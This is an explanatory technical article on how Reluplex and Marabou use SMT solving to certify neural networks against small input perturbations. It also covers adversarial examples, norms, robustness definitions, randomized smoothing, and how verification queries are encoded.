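# Reluplex and Marabou: certifying neural networks against small input perturbations with SMT solving

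## Background: networks, small perturbations and satisfiability solvers

Reluplex and Marabou are programs that prove statements about neural networks. A typical question is whether any change to an image, up to a stated size, can make a network label it differently. The program either returns such a change or proves that none exists among the infinitely many possible changes up to that size. Reluplex appeared in 2017, Marabou succeeded it in 2019, and a second version of Marabou followed in 2024. Both belong to the field of neural network verification, which borrows its methods from hardware and software verification.

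### ReLU networks

A feed-forward network arranges its nodes in layers. The input layer holds the numbers that describe the input, for example one brightness value per pixel. Each node in a later layer multiplies every value in the previous layer by a weight, then adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get a number z. The hidden nodes, which lie between the input and output layers, apply an activation function to z before passing on the result. The relevant function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves a positive z unchanged and turns a negative z into 0. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write a whole layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_{i−1} + B_i), where V_i lists the values of layer i, W_i holds the weights and B_i the biases. The weights and biases are set by training and stay fixed during verification.

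A ReLU has an active phase, when z is at least 0 and the output is z, and an inactive phase, when z is at most 0 and the output is 0. The function is linear within each phase, so if every ReLU stays in one phase, the network reduces to weighted sums of its inputs, which are easy to reason about. The network is harder to reason about when changing the input switches some ReLUs between phases.

A classifier's output layer has one score per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks, prototypes of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In these networks, the lowest score instead marks the advised manoeuvre.

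A toy classifier makes the arithmetic concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden nodes and two labels, A and B:

- h₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- score of A = h₁
- score of B = h₂ + 0.05

On the input (0.5, 0.6), h₁ is 0.1 and h₂ is 0. A scores 0.1, B scores 0.05, and the label is A.

### Adversarial examples

If the input moves slightly, to (0.53, 0.56), A's score drops to 0.03 while B's stays at 0.05, so the label becomes B. The same effect came as a surprise in large image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals by eye. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series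 of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after such changes. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered inputs adversarial examples, a term still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) explains the idea with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a seemingly identical picture that it labels incorrectly.

These changes reduce a network's accuracy far more than random noise does. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, whose brightness was on a scale from 0 to 1. The digits became barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth the size of the noise reduced its accuracy to zero.

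In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a node sums n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker raises each input by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. Every shift then increases the sum, which grows by ε·m·n in total. For a digit image of 784 pixels, with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum grows by 0.784, although no pixel has moved by more than a hundredth of its range. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to build an attack that takes little compute, the fast gradient sign method, which finds the direction that raises the network's error for each pixel and moves the pixel by ε that way. With ε = 0.25, one of their digit classifiers misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

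A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled, since anyone can run it on the altered input and see the wrong label. A failed attack is weak evidence that no adversarial example exists, because attacks of this kind follow the local slope of the network's error and can stop at a point that is only the worst in its neighbourhood. Szegedy and colleagues described their own search as an approximation, because finding the closest misclassified image exactly is a hard problem, and they said that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. A tester can't try every altered image either. Even if each of 784 pixels could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2^784 images to run, roughly 10^236.

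*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples from a single 2018 conference. All nine were said to withstand an attacker who knew the network in full, but seven seemed strong because their gradients misled attacks. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other in part.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built cases for *SoundnessBench* in which a misclassified input is known to exist but standard attacks fail to find it. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks around them, then discarded every chosen input that a stronger attack could still find, which left 206 cases.

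### Measuring a small change

"Small" needs a number, and a norm supplies it. The change from (0.5, 0.6) to (0.53, 0.56) is +0.03 in the first input and −0.04 in the second. Its size depends on the norm:

| Norm | Rule | Size of (0.03, −0.04) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| l_1 | add up the absolute changes | 0.07 |
| l_2 | square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.05 |
| l_∞ | take the largest absolute change | 0.04 |

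All inputs within l_p distance ε of an unperturbed input, called the clean input, form an l_p ball of radius ε, where p is 1, 2 or ∞. In two dimensions, the l_1 ball is a diamond, the l_2 ball a disc and the l_∞ ball a square. The choice of p matters more in high dimensions, because the l_∞ ball lets every pixel change by up to ε at the same time, while the l_1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes across all pixels to ε.

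Szegedy and colleagues minimised the l_2 norm, while Goodfellow and colleagues preferred l_∞ because sensors have limited precision. An image that stores 8 bits per pixel discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that, however many pixels they affect. Katz and colleagues also use l_∞ to define local robustness, the property that every input in the ball receives the same label as the clean input. This norm is also practical for a solver because the ball is a box, with each input coordinate between two fixed numbers.

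### From SAT to SMT

Proving local robustness means ruling out a violation everywhere in the ball, and Reluplex and Marabou draw on satisfiability solving to do this. Its basic form, the SAT problem, is to decide whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) describes how most current SAT solvers work. The solver guesses a value for one variable and derives whatever that guess forces. If it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses responsible, records a new clause that forbids this combination, and backs up. It stops when every variable has a value without conflict, or when no combination remains.

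True-or-false variables cannot express weights and pixel values. Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, lets the formula contain statements from some other branch of mathematics, here inequalities between real numbers. An SMT solver splits the work between a SAT engine, which handles the logic, and a theory solver, which handles the arithmetic. Leofante and colleagues give this example:

x ≥ y, and (y > 0 or x > 0), and y ≤ 0.

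To check whether x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and (x > 0 or y > 0) can all hold, the SAT engine treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable, without interpreting the arithmetic. Since y ≤ 0 rules out y > 0, it must make x > 0 true. It passes x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 to the theory solver, which finds a solution such as x = 1 and y = 0, so the formula is satisfiable. If the first inequality is y ≥ x instead, the SAT engine makes the same choices, but the theory solver finds that y ≥ x, y ≤ 0 and x > 0 contradict one another. The SAT engine then adds a clause that forbids this combination. No other combination is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

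Reluplex and Marabou use the arithmetic of linear programs. A linear program is a list of equations and inequalities in which variables are only multiplied by constants and added together. It usually includes a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as profit or cost, but a verifier can often omit this and check only whether any numbers satisfy the whole list. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the mid-twentieth century, does this by starting from a trial assignment that satisfies the equations and adjusting variables that lie outside their permitted ranges, one after another. It stops when every variable is within its range or when it finds one that cannot be brought within range.

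A ReLU does not fit into a linear program because it contains an "or". y = max(0, z) means that either z ≥ 0 and y = z (the active phase), or z ≤ 0 and y = 0 (the inactive phase). Fixing the phase of every ReLU leaves only linear constraints, which simplex can solve. A general-purpose SMT solver could therefore use its SAT engine to choose the phases and its theory solver to check each choice. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n choices, and Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid going through most of them.

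### Why UNSAT is the good verdict

Local robustness is a claim about all inputs in a ball, whereas a satisfiability solver searches for a single assignment that satisfies its constraints. Robustness is therefore checked by having the solver search for a counterexample. The solver receives a query, which is a set of constraints that describe the network, the ball and a wrong label. In the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac (2026) defines the general problem as deciding whether some input meets a given input condition while its output violates a given output condition. If the result is UNSAT, no such input exists and the property holds. If it is SAT, the property fails, and the satisfying values are a counterexample.

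For the toy classifier at (0.5, 0.6), the query is whether the l_∞ ball contains an input at which B scores at least as much as A, so a tie counts as a violation. When ε = 0.02, x₁ is at most 0.52 and x₂ is at least 0.58, so x₂ − x₁ is at least 0.06 throughout the ball. The first ReLU is therefore active and the second inactive everywhere in it, so A scores at least 0.06 and B scores exactly 0.05. The constraints are contradictory, so the verdict is UNSAT. This proves that no point in the square is a violation, which sampling could not do. When ε = 0.04, the verdict is SAT, with (0.53, 0.56) as one counterexample. The verdict changes at ε = 0.025, where the two scores can first tie.

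The term "SAT" can be confusing because it names both the basic problem and the verdict that a violation exists. The convention has spread well beyond these two tools. In the field's annual competition, every specification defines the conditions for a counterexample, and showing that they are unsatisfiable counts as proving the property (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

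### The tools, from 2010 to 2024

Attempts to give guarantees about neural networks go back at least to 2001, but Leofante and colleagues date automated verification from a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. Their networks used smooth, curved activation functions, which the available solvers handled badly, so they replaced the network with an approximation whose safety implied the safety of the original. If the solver found a violation that only the approximation had, they refined the approximation and tried again.

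The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) describes the case study, a network with only three hidden nodes that predicted the position of a robot arm. The property to verify was that the prediction would stay within set bounds. The post argues that this is not very impressive, since a programmer can simply clip an output to the permitted range, and raises the question of what "safe" could mean for a classifier. It suggests that a later idea of Pulina and Tacchella's might provide the answer: inputs close to a known example should produce outputs close to that example's. Local robustness is a property of this type. Pulina and Tacchella's 2012 follow-up handled networks of at most 20 hidden nodes.

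Reluplex scaled verification up to networks with 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues built the ReLU into the theory solver instead of relying on a general-purpose solver. They extended the simplex algorithm to repair violated ReLU constraints as well as out-of-range variables.

Marabou began in 2019 as a rewrite of Reluplex from scratch, with its own linear-programming engine in place of a borrowed one. The first release handled only ReLUs and the maximum function. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, which handles more than ten types of non-linear constraint and can write out a proof for an UNSAT verdict. By default, it searches with a new procedure, DeepSoI, instead of the Reluplex algorithm. Marabou came second overall in the 2023 competition. It is not among the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, though Isac was still teaching researchers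 to use it in July of that year.

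## What certification within a radius means

In symbols, a network F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) = F(x).

Here F(x) is the label that the network gives to x, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change in the chosen norm. The statement must hold for every input in the ball, so a single input with a label other than F(x) makes it false. The definition does not depend on the true label of x. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses this definition, with the l_∞ norm.

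A certified radius is a radius for which someone has proved local robustness at x. It is usually smaller than the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that distance as

r* = inf { ‖x − x′‖ : F(x′) ≠ F(x) },

where "inf" stands for the greatest lower bound. Local robustness holds at every radius below r* and fails at every radius above it. No certified radius can exceed r*, but it may fall well short, because the solver ran out of time or nobody tried a larger radius. Around one ACAS Xu input, for example, Reluplex proved local robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so r* lies somewhere in that range. Around three of the other four inputs that Katz and colleagues tested, it proved local robustness at 0.1, the largest radius they tried. They concluded that each input needs its own acceptable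 threshold.

### A one-input example

A network with a single input x and the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value |x|, because the first term is x when x is positive, the second is −x when x is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the label is B when the output is at least 0.5, and A otherwise. The clean input 0.2 then gives the output 0.2 and the label A.

In one dimension the ball is the interval from 0.2 − ε to 0.2 + ε. Its right end is farthest from zero, so the largest output in the ball is 0.2 + ε. This is below 0.5 exactly when ε is below 0.3, and a solver can certify the network at every such radius. At ε = 0.3 the ball includes the input 0.5, which has the label B, so r* is 0.3 and local robustness fails at r* itself. A radius of 0.3 could also be certified if B required an output above 0.5 instead of at least 0.5.

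For ε = 0.25, the ball runs from −0.05 to 0.45, and the query requires an output of at least 0.5. If x is at least 0, the output is x, which is at most 0.45. If x is at most 0, the output is −x, which is at most 0.05. Both are below 0.5, so the verdict is UNSAT. Both ReLUs switch phase at x = 0, inside this ball, but local robustness only requires the label to stay the same, which it does.

### Attacks and samples that find nothing

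At ε = 0.3, exactly one input in the ball has the label B, and random sampling will almost surely miss it. Katz and colleagues noted the same weakness in an earlier method that checked a finite set of points instead of the whole ball. That method's UNSAT results hold only if the points represent the whole ball, while an UNSAT result from Reluplex also rules out irregularities between the points.

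Attacks can also miss violations, so the share of inputs on which an attack fails is an upper bound on the share at which the network is robust. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of measuring robustness on small image classifiers. More than 98% of the points sampled at random from the balls satisfied a strict condition, under which the true label had to score above a fixed threshold. Marabou proved local robustness at ε = 0.1 for only 1.5% of 200 clothing pictures on a normally trained network. The comparison is rough, since the networks given to Marabou had only 30 hidden nodes, but it gives an idea of how much random sampling can overstate robustness.

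*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) argues that exact solvers can be too conservative when adversarial examples are rare, because they treat all violations equally. The example at ε = 0.3 is an extreme case, since the SAT verdict depends on a single point. That verdict is appropriate if someone can choose the input, but too strict if the only threat is random sensor noise.

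### Randomized smoothing

Some certificates hold only with high probability. Randomized smoothing, the best-known method of this kind, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. This vote defines a new classifier, the smoothed classifier. If the winning label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has p₂, the smoothed classifier keeps its label within the l_2 radius

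r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The exact probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from samples and uses a cautious low value for p₁ and a cautious high one for p₂. There is still a small chance that the estimates are wrong and the certificate is false. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying l_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report that certificates on a public leaderboard are usually expected to have a confidence of at least 99.9%.

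Noise with σ = 0.5 pushes the one-input network's output at x = 0.2 to 0.5 or more in about 35.5% of draws. The other 64.5% get label A, so the formula gives a radius of about 0.19. This radius applies to the smoothed classifier, which is a different function from the original network. At x = 0.48, for instance, the network outputs label A, but slightly more than half of the noisy copies get label B, so the smoothed classifier outputs B.

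Smoothing has the large practical advantage that it works with almost any architecture and needs no access to the inside of the network, because it only runs the network many times. But Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that these runs take a lot of computation and every prediction needs them. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. A solver such as Marabou leaves the network unchanged, and its UNSAT verdict carries no probability of failure.

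### Bounds on how far the outputs move

Even among users of Marabou, "local robustness" has more than one meaning. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, keep the l_∞ ball but replace the condition on the label with one on the outputs N(x):

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_∞ ≤ ε: ‖N(x′) − N(x)‖_∞ ≤ τ.

No output may change by more than a tolerance τ (written δ in the paper). The paper gives this inequality as the query's output condition, although by its own convention a query normally describes the unsafe outputs. Taken literally, every such query would be SAT, because the clean input leaves the outputs unchanged and so satisfies the condition. The solver must be given the opposite condition, that some output changes by more than τ.

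Neither definition implies the other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an image of a digit that a network labels 7 with 51% confidence. If a small change to the image lowers the confidence to 49%, the label can flip even though the output has barely changed. A small change that raises the confidence to 91% leaves the label the same, but they regard such a large jump in the output as a fault that the label-based definition misses.

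If the winning score leads the runner-up by more than 2τ, a network that meets the definition limiting score changes to τ also meets the one requiring the label to stay the same, because the winner can lose at most τ and any rival can gain at most τ. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed to use this fact. These networks have a low Lipschitz constant L, where the outputs never change by more than L times the change in the input. In the l_∞ norm, the lead divided by 2L is then a certified radius, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

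Without such a lead, the results can differ widely. Casadio and colleagues trained one network to limit how fast its outputs change, then ran both kinds of query in Marabou on the same 200 pictures of clothing. The outputs ranged from −100 to 100, τ was 10 and ε was 0.1. Marabou proved the bound on the outputs for 100% of the pictures and an unchanged label for 34%. A reader who sees "robust at ε = 0.1" therefore needs to know which property the solver proved. For a controller that outputs a number, such as the one in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), a bound on the outputs is the natural choice because there is no label to preserve.

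### Certified accuracy and global robustness

Local robustness concerns one input. To describe a whole network, researchers usually report its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate at a fixed ε. Inputs on which the solver times out count as failures, so certified accuracy can understate but not overstate the network's robustness on the test set.

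Certified accuracy also supports a statistical claim about new inputs. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if true labels do not change within a ball, no attacker who stays within the balls can push the network's accuracy below its certified accuracy on the population the inputs come from. A test set only estimates the population figure, but Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the error. With 100 randomly drawn test inputs, the population figure is at most about 15 percentage points lower than the measured one, with 99% confidence. With 10,000 inputs, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points.

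Global robustness is a stronger property that covers all inputs. Katz and colleagues state it using two copies of the same network, one with input x₁ and the other with input x₂. The solver may choose both inputs. If the distance between x₁ and x₂ is at most ε, each output of one copy must be within τ of the same output of the other. The one-input network satisfies this property for τ = ε, because changing x by at most ε changes |x| by at most ε.

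The test takes a lot of computation for larger networks, because two copies have twice as many ReLUs and there is no small ball to narrow the search. Katz and colleagues managed it only on small networks. The standard file format for queries also allowed only one application of one network. Users had to merge the copies into a single network first, which kept solvers from reusing what they had derived about one copy for the other. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds direct support for several applications of the same network.

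Global robustness normally limits how much a network's outputs can change, because almost every network would fail a version that required the label to stay the same. The one-input network labels 0.4999 as A and 0.5 as B, so it fails the label version for any ε above 0.0001. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that only very artificial functions can use several labels and still satisfy the label version, since a strip of width ε would have to separate each label's region from the next. Cullen and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to let the network abstain inside such a strip.

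### Three awkward cases

A network can be certified robust and still be useless. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which makes it locally robust everywhere, at every radius. But on ten equally common classes, this classifier is right 10% of the time, so its certified accuracy is also only 10%.

A solver can also certify a network at an input that the network mislabels. Suppose the true label in the one-input example changes from A to B at 0.7, while the network still switches at 0.5. The network then labels every input between 0.5 and 0.6 as B, although the true label is A. A solver will correctly certify the network at 0.55 with radius 0.05, even though it "remains confidently wrong" throughout the ball, in Brau and colleagues' words. Casadio and colleagues' label-based definition avoids this by requiring the network to give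 the true label across the ball, so the property fails whenever the clean input is mislabelled. The drawback is that a single verdict then covers both whether the network is right and whether it is stable.

A ball can contain inputs with different true labels. Suppose instead that the true label changes from A to B at 0.4. The certificate at 0.2 with ε = 0.25 then proves that the network misclassifies 0.42, because it guarantees the label A for an input that truly belongs to B. Casadio and colleagues warn that requiring the same label across such balls can make a specification contradict itself. If 0.2 truly belongs to A and 0.6 to B, no network can be both correct and certified at the two inputs with ε = 0.2, because both balls contain 0.4. To avoid this, ε has to stay below half the distance between the closest differently labelled inputs. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that differently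 labelled inputs in standard datasets are far enough apart for the radii in common use.

### From a certificate to safety in use

People rarely want a certificate for its own sake. They want to conclude that small perturbations will not cause errors once the network is in use. That conclusion needs four premises besides the certificates:

1. The ball contains the changes that matter.
2. The label of the clean input is right.
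3. The inputs met in use resemble the certified ones.
4. The function that the solver verified is the program that runs.

The ball may not contain the changes that matter. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the classic version of this objection. It looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes, and found no compelling example. People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no clean input to stay close to. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

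Gilmer and colleagues also argue that l_p distance is a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes some pixels by the full brightness range wherever a black line meets a white background. The l_∞ distance is then 1, far outside any ball that a solver is likely to certify. Pictures at the same l_2 distance from the original can also look very different from one another. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Carlini, Reluplex developer Katz and colleagues, calls the choice of distance "a difficult question" and uses l_p norms for consistency with earlier work.

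Cullen and colleagues add that a certificate in one norm may offer little protection in another. An l_∞ certificate with radius ε also covers the l_1 and l_2 balls of the same radius, because both lie inside the l_∞ ball. An l_1 or l_2 certificate guarantees much less in l_∞. For an image of 784 pixels, an l_2 certificate with radius 1 covers l_∞ changes only up to 1/28, about 0.036.

Mangal and colleagues defend l_p balls as a minimum requirement. They argue that a network that changes its answer because of invisible noise is unfit for safety-critical work, whatever else an attacker might do. They also doubt that anyone can write a general definition of "looks the same" that a solver could use. If a second network judged the similarity, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once.

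Katz and colleagues define a property by linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, so Reluplex and Marabou can check any input set that such constraints describe, not only a ball. To cover changes in lighting, for example, a user can add one variable t between −0.3 and 0.3 and set every pixel to its clean value plus t. This set includes changes much larger than a typical ε, but every pixel must change by the same amount. Shifts by a whole number of pixels are easier still, since there are only a few shifted images to run through the network. Rotations are harder because pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. The l_2 ball has a curved boundary, so linear constraints can only approximate it.

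Checking some sets of perturbations takes many queries. If an attacker may change any three pixels of a 784-pixel image by any amount, there are about 80 million choices of pixels, each with its own region to check. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) discusses this kind of growth and notes that certified defences against patches must likewise consider every patch position.

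Recent work also uses neural networks to define the input set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models, which produce artificial data, to represent shifts such as changes in the weather. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) encodes a network that generates hostile radio noise, together with a limit on the noise's power. These sets can be more realistic than a ball, but, as the 2025 work acknowledges, a guarantee about artificial fog applies to real fog only to the extent that the generator is accurate.

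The objection is strongest when people use a certificate for images as evidence of security, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within the certified radius. It is much weaker against claims about sensor error. The ACAS Xu networks take five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Human perception is irrelevant there, and it makes sense to specify a limit on the error in each input.

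The existence of a certificate does not show whether an input has been attacked. Cullen and colleagues consider a system that receives an input from outside and computes a certificate for it, without knowing the true label or whether someone has already altered the input. In the earlier example, the true label changes at 0.7 but the network switches at 0.5. Suppose an attacker takes the input 0.45, which the network correctly labels A, and raises it to 0.55. The network now answers B, and a certificate with radius 0.05 exists for that wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues fear that people will treat a certificate as evidence that the input is clean, and they describe the likely result as "security theater".

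Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes a certification check at radius ε is not an adversarial example, assuming the attacker moved it by at most ε. This does not contradict the example above, where the attacker moved the input by 0.1, farther than the radius checked. A check at radius 0.1 around 0.55 would fail, because the ball includes 0.45, where the label is A. Passing a check at the full size of the attack guarantees that the network gives the altered input the same label as the original, but not that this label is correct.

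Exact solvers are generally too slow to check inputs as they arrive. Mangal and colleagues cite 2021 results in which leading methods took up to five minutes per input and settled at most 80% of the cases on a small image network. Reluplex and Marabou are therefore better suited to testing before deployment, when people can compare the network's labels for clean inputs with known answers. This comparison largely answers the objection about wrong labels for the inputs tested, but later inputs have only the statistical assurance that certified accuracy provides.

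A certificate at 0.2 with radius 0.25 covers inputs only up to 0.45, and the next input may be 0.48. For a 784-pixel image, an l_∞ ball with ε = 0.1 contains at most 0.2^784 of all possible pixel settings, or about one part in 10^548. Most of those settings look like static, so this fraction overstates the problem, but a new photograph will almost never fall inside the ball around an old one. Developers therefore assume that new inputs resemble the certified ones and that the network will behave around them as it did around the test inputs.

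Hoeffding's inequality justifies this only if the new inputs come from the same population as the test set, which is often in doubt. Cullen and colleagues argue that the standard image collections are too narrow for certification results on them to transfer reliably to other data. A larger test set reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't establish whether the results hold for images from a camera in a different country or a season that the collection lacks.

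It is better, where possible, to verify a whole region of inputs than balls around individual examples. Katz and colleagues did this for two properties on 42 of the ACAS Xu networks. Each property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" in a given range of situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs cover every input in that range, including those that no test set contains, and rule out an answer that the specification itself identifies as wrong. This is possible because engineers can describe the dangerous situations with inequalities on five numbers. Nobody has a comparable description of every picture that shows a stop sign, so verification of image classifiers still relies on balls around examples.

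Certification assumes that the verified function matches the program that runs. Roy and colleagues note that solvers often treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although computers run it with rounded ones. Certification software can also have faults. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes two bugs and a rounding problem in an existing Lipschitz-based certifier. One of these flaws let an attacker pass off non-robust inputs as robust.

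## Turning the robustness question into constraints, and why it is hard to decide

A query describes a violation of the property the user wants to prove. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) writes such queries as P(x) ∧ ¬Q(N(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". P is a condition on the input x, and Q is the property that the network's output N(x) should have. For local robustness, P confines x to the ball, and ¬Q requires the network to give x a different label from the clean input's.

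### The network

A query has one variable for each network input and each network output, and two for each ReLU, one for its input z and one for its output. Katz and colleagues call the ReLU's two variables backward-facing and forward-facing, because z connects the node to the previous layer and the output connects it to the next. Linear equations express the weights and biases.

Take the toy classifier again, with the clean input (0.5, 0.6) and ε = 0.04 in the l_∞ norm. Writing s_A and s_B for the two scores, the whole query is:

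| Part of the query | Constraints |
| --- | --- |
| Ball | 0.46 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.54 and 0.56 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.64 |
| Weights into the hidden nodes | z₁ = x₂ − x₁ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ |
| ReLUs | h₁ = max(0, z₁) and h₂ = max(0, z₂) |
| Weights into the outputs | s_A = h₁ and s_B = h₂ + 0.05 |
| Violation | s_B ≥ s_A |

The input (0.53, 0.56) gives z₁ = 0.03, z₂ = −0.03, h₁ = 0.03, h₂ = 0, s_A = 0.03 and s_B = 0.05. These eight numbers satisfy every constraint, so the verdict is SAT.

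Without the ReLU constraints, this query would be a linear program. The same is true for larger networks, and the query grows in proportion to the network's size. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs, 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, the query has 610 variables, 305 linear equations and 300 ReLU constraints.

The equations are linear because the weights are fixed numbers. If the weights could vary too, for example because of memory faults, the equations would contain products of unknowns. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that verification is then hard even for networks without ReLUs, which are easy to verify when the weights are fixed.

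Marabou usually reads the network from a file, and the user adds constraints for the ball and the violation in a few lines of Python. Wu and colleagues explain that a user can also constrain hidden nodes. For example, setting the lower bound of z to 0 restricts the query to inputs for which the ReLU applied to z is active.

### The rival labels

A violation is a single inequality when there are two labels, but with ten labels it is nine inequalities joined by "or", since any of the nine rival labels may win. A list of linear constraints cannot express "or", because all of its entries must hold together, so the user can run one query per rival label. The network is locally robust if all nine queries return UNSAT, and a single SAT result shows that it is not. Carlini and colleagues treated each wrong label separately in this way, so ten images of digits with nine wrong labels each required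 90 searches for every combination of network and norm.

A single query can also cover all the rivals. Carlini and colleagues point out that max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, so a solver that supports ReLUs can also compute a maximum. Eight such steps give the highest of nine rival scores, which the query then compares with the clean label's score. This replaces nine queries with one but adds eight ReLUs.

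Some properties need only one query. An ACAS Xu network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so the property that it never advises "clear of conflict" fails when that advisory's score is no higher than any of the other four. A single query can list these four inequalities because they must all hold at once.

Counting ties as violations avoids strict inequalities, which Katz and colleagues leave out for simplicity, although some versions of simplex can handle them. For the toy classifier at ε = 0.025, the only violation is a tie at (0.525, 0.575), where both scores are 0.05. Whether the label changes there depends on how the program breaks ties. An UNSAT verdict doesn't have this ambiguity because it also rules out ties.

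### The three kinds of ball

The l_∞ ball is the easiest to encode. Each input can range from ε below its clean value to ε above it, cut off at the limits of valid inputs, such as 0 and 1 for brightness. A 784-pixel image needs 784 ranges and no new variables.

For the l_1 ball, the query needs the absolute value |d| of the change d in each input, which is not linear. Carlini and colleagues expressed it with a ReLU:

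|d| = ReLU(2d) − d.

For d = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for d = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. Reluplex could therefore handle the l_1 norm without code changes, but every input added a ReLU. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, that meant 784 extra ReLUs for a network with fewer than 100 hidden nodes. Searches for the closest adversarial example became much slower. On a normally trained network, Reluplex completed 38 of 90 searches in the l_∞ norm but only 6 of 90 in the l_1 norm. Part of this gap arose because the l_1 searches also started from more distant examples and needed more queries.

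Linear constraints alone can replace these extra ReLUs. For each change d_i, the query can include a new variable t_i with t_i ≥ d_i and t_i ≥ −d_i, and require the sum of all t_i to be at most ε. Each t_i is then at least |d_i|, so no input outside the ball can satisfy the constraints. Every input inside the ball satisfies them with t_i = |d_i|, so the encoding is exact.

The l_2 ball requires d₁² + … + d_n² ≤ ε², but linear arithmetic does not allow variables to be squared. Marabou 2.0 can handle some curved functions by refining linear approximations of them, but Wu and colleagues report that this mode supports only the sigmoid and tanh activation functions. According to *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020), many of the verifiers that scale best do not support the l_2 norm. That paper's method computes Euclidean distances with dot products instead of solving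 constraints. Graphics processors compute dot products quickly, but the method sometimes returns "unknown".

Marabou users can approximate the Euclidean norm with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, as Mandal and colleagues did for a spacecraft controller with a non-linear limit on velocity.

The same idea replaces a two-dimensional ball, which is a disc, with a polygon. The constraints |d₁| ≤ ε, |d₂| ≤ ε and |d₁| + |d₂| ≤ √2·ε describe an octagon that just encloses the disc and has about 5% more area. If the verdict for the octagon is UNSAT, the network is also robust on the disc. If the verdict is SAT, the counterexample may lie in a corner outside the disc, so the user has to measure its distance from the clean input. A counterexample farther away than ε does not show whether the network is robust on the disc. With an octagon inside the disc, every counterexample is genuine, but an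 UNSAT verdict does not cover the part of the disc outside the octagon.

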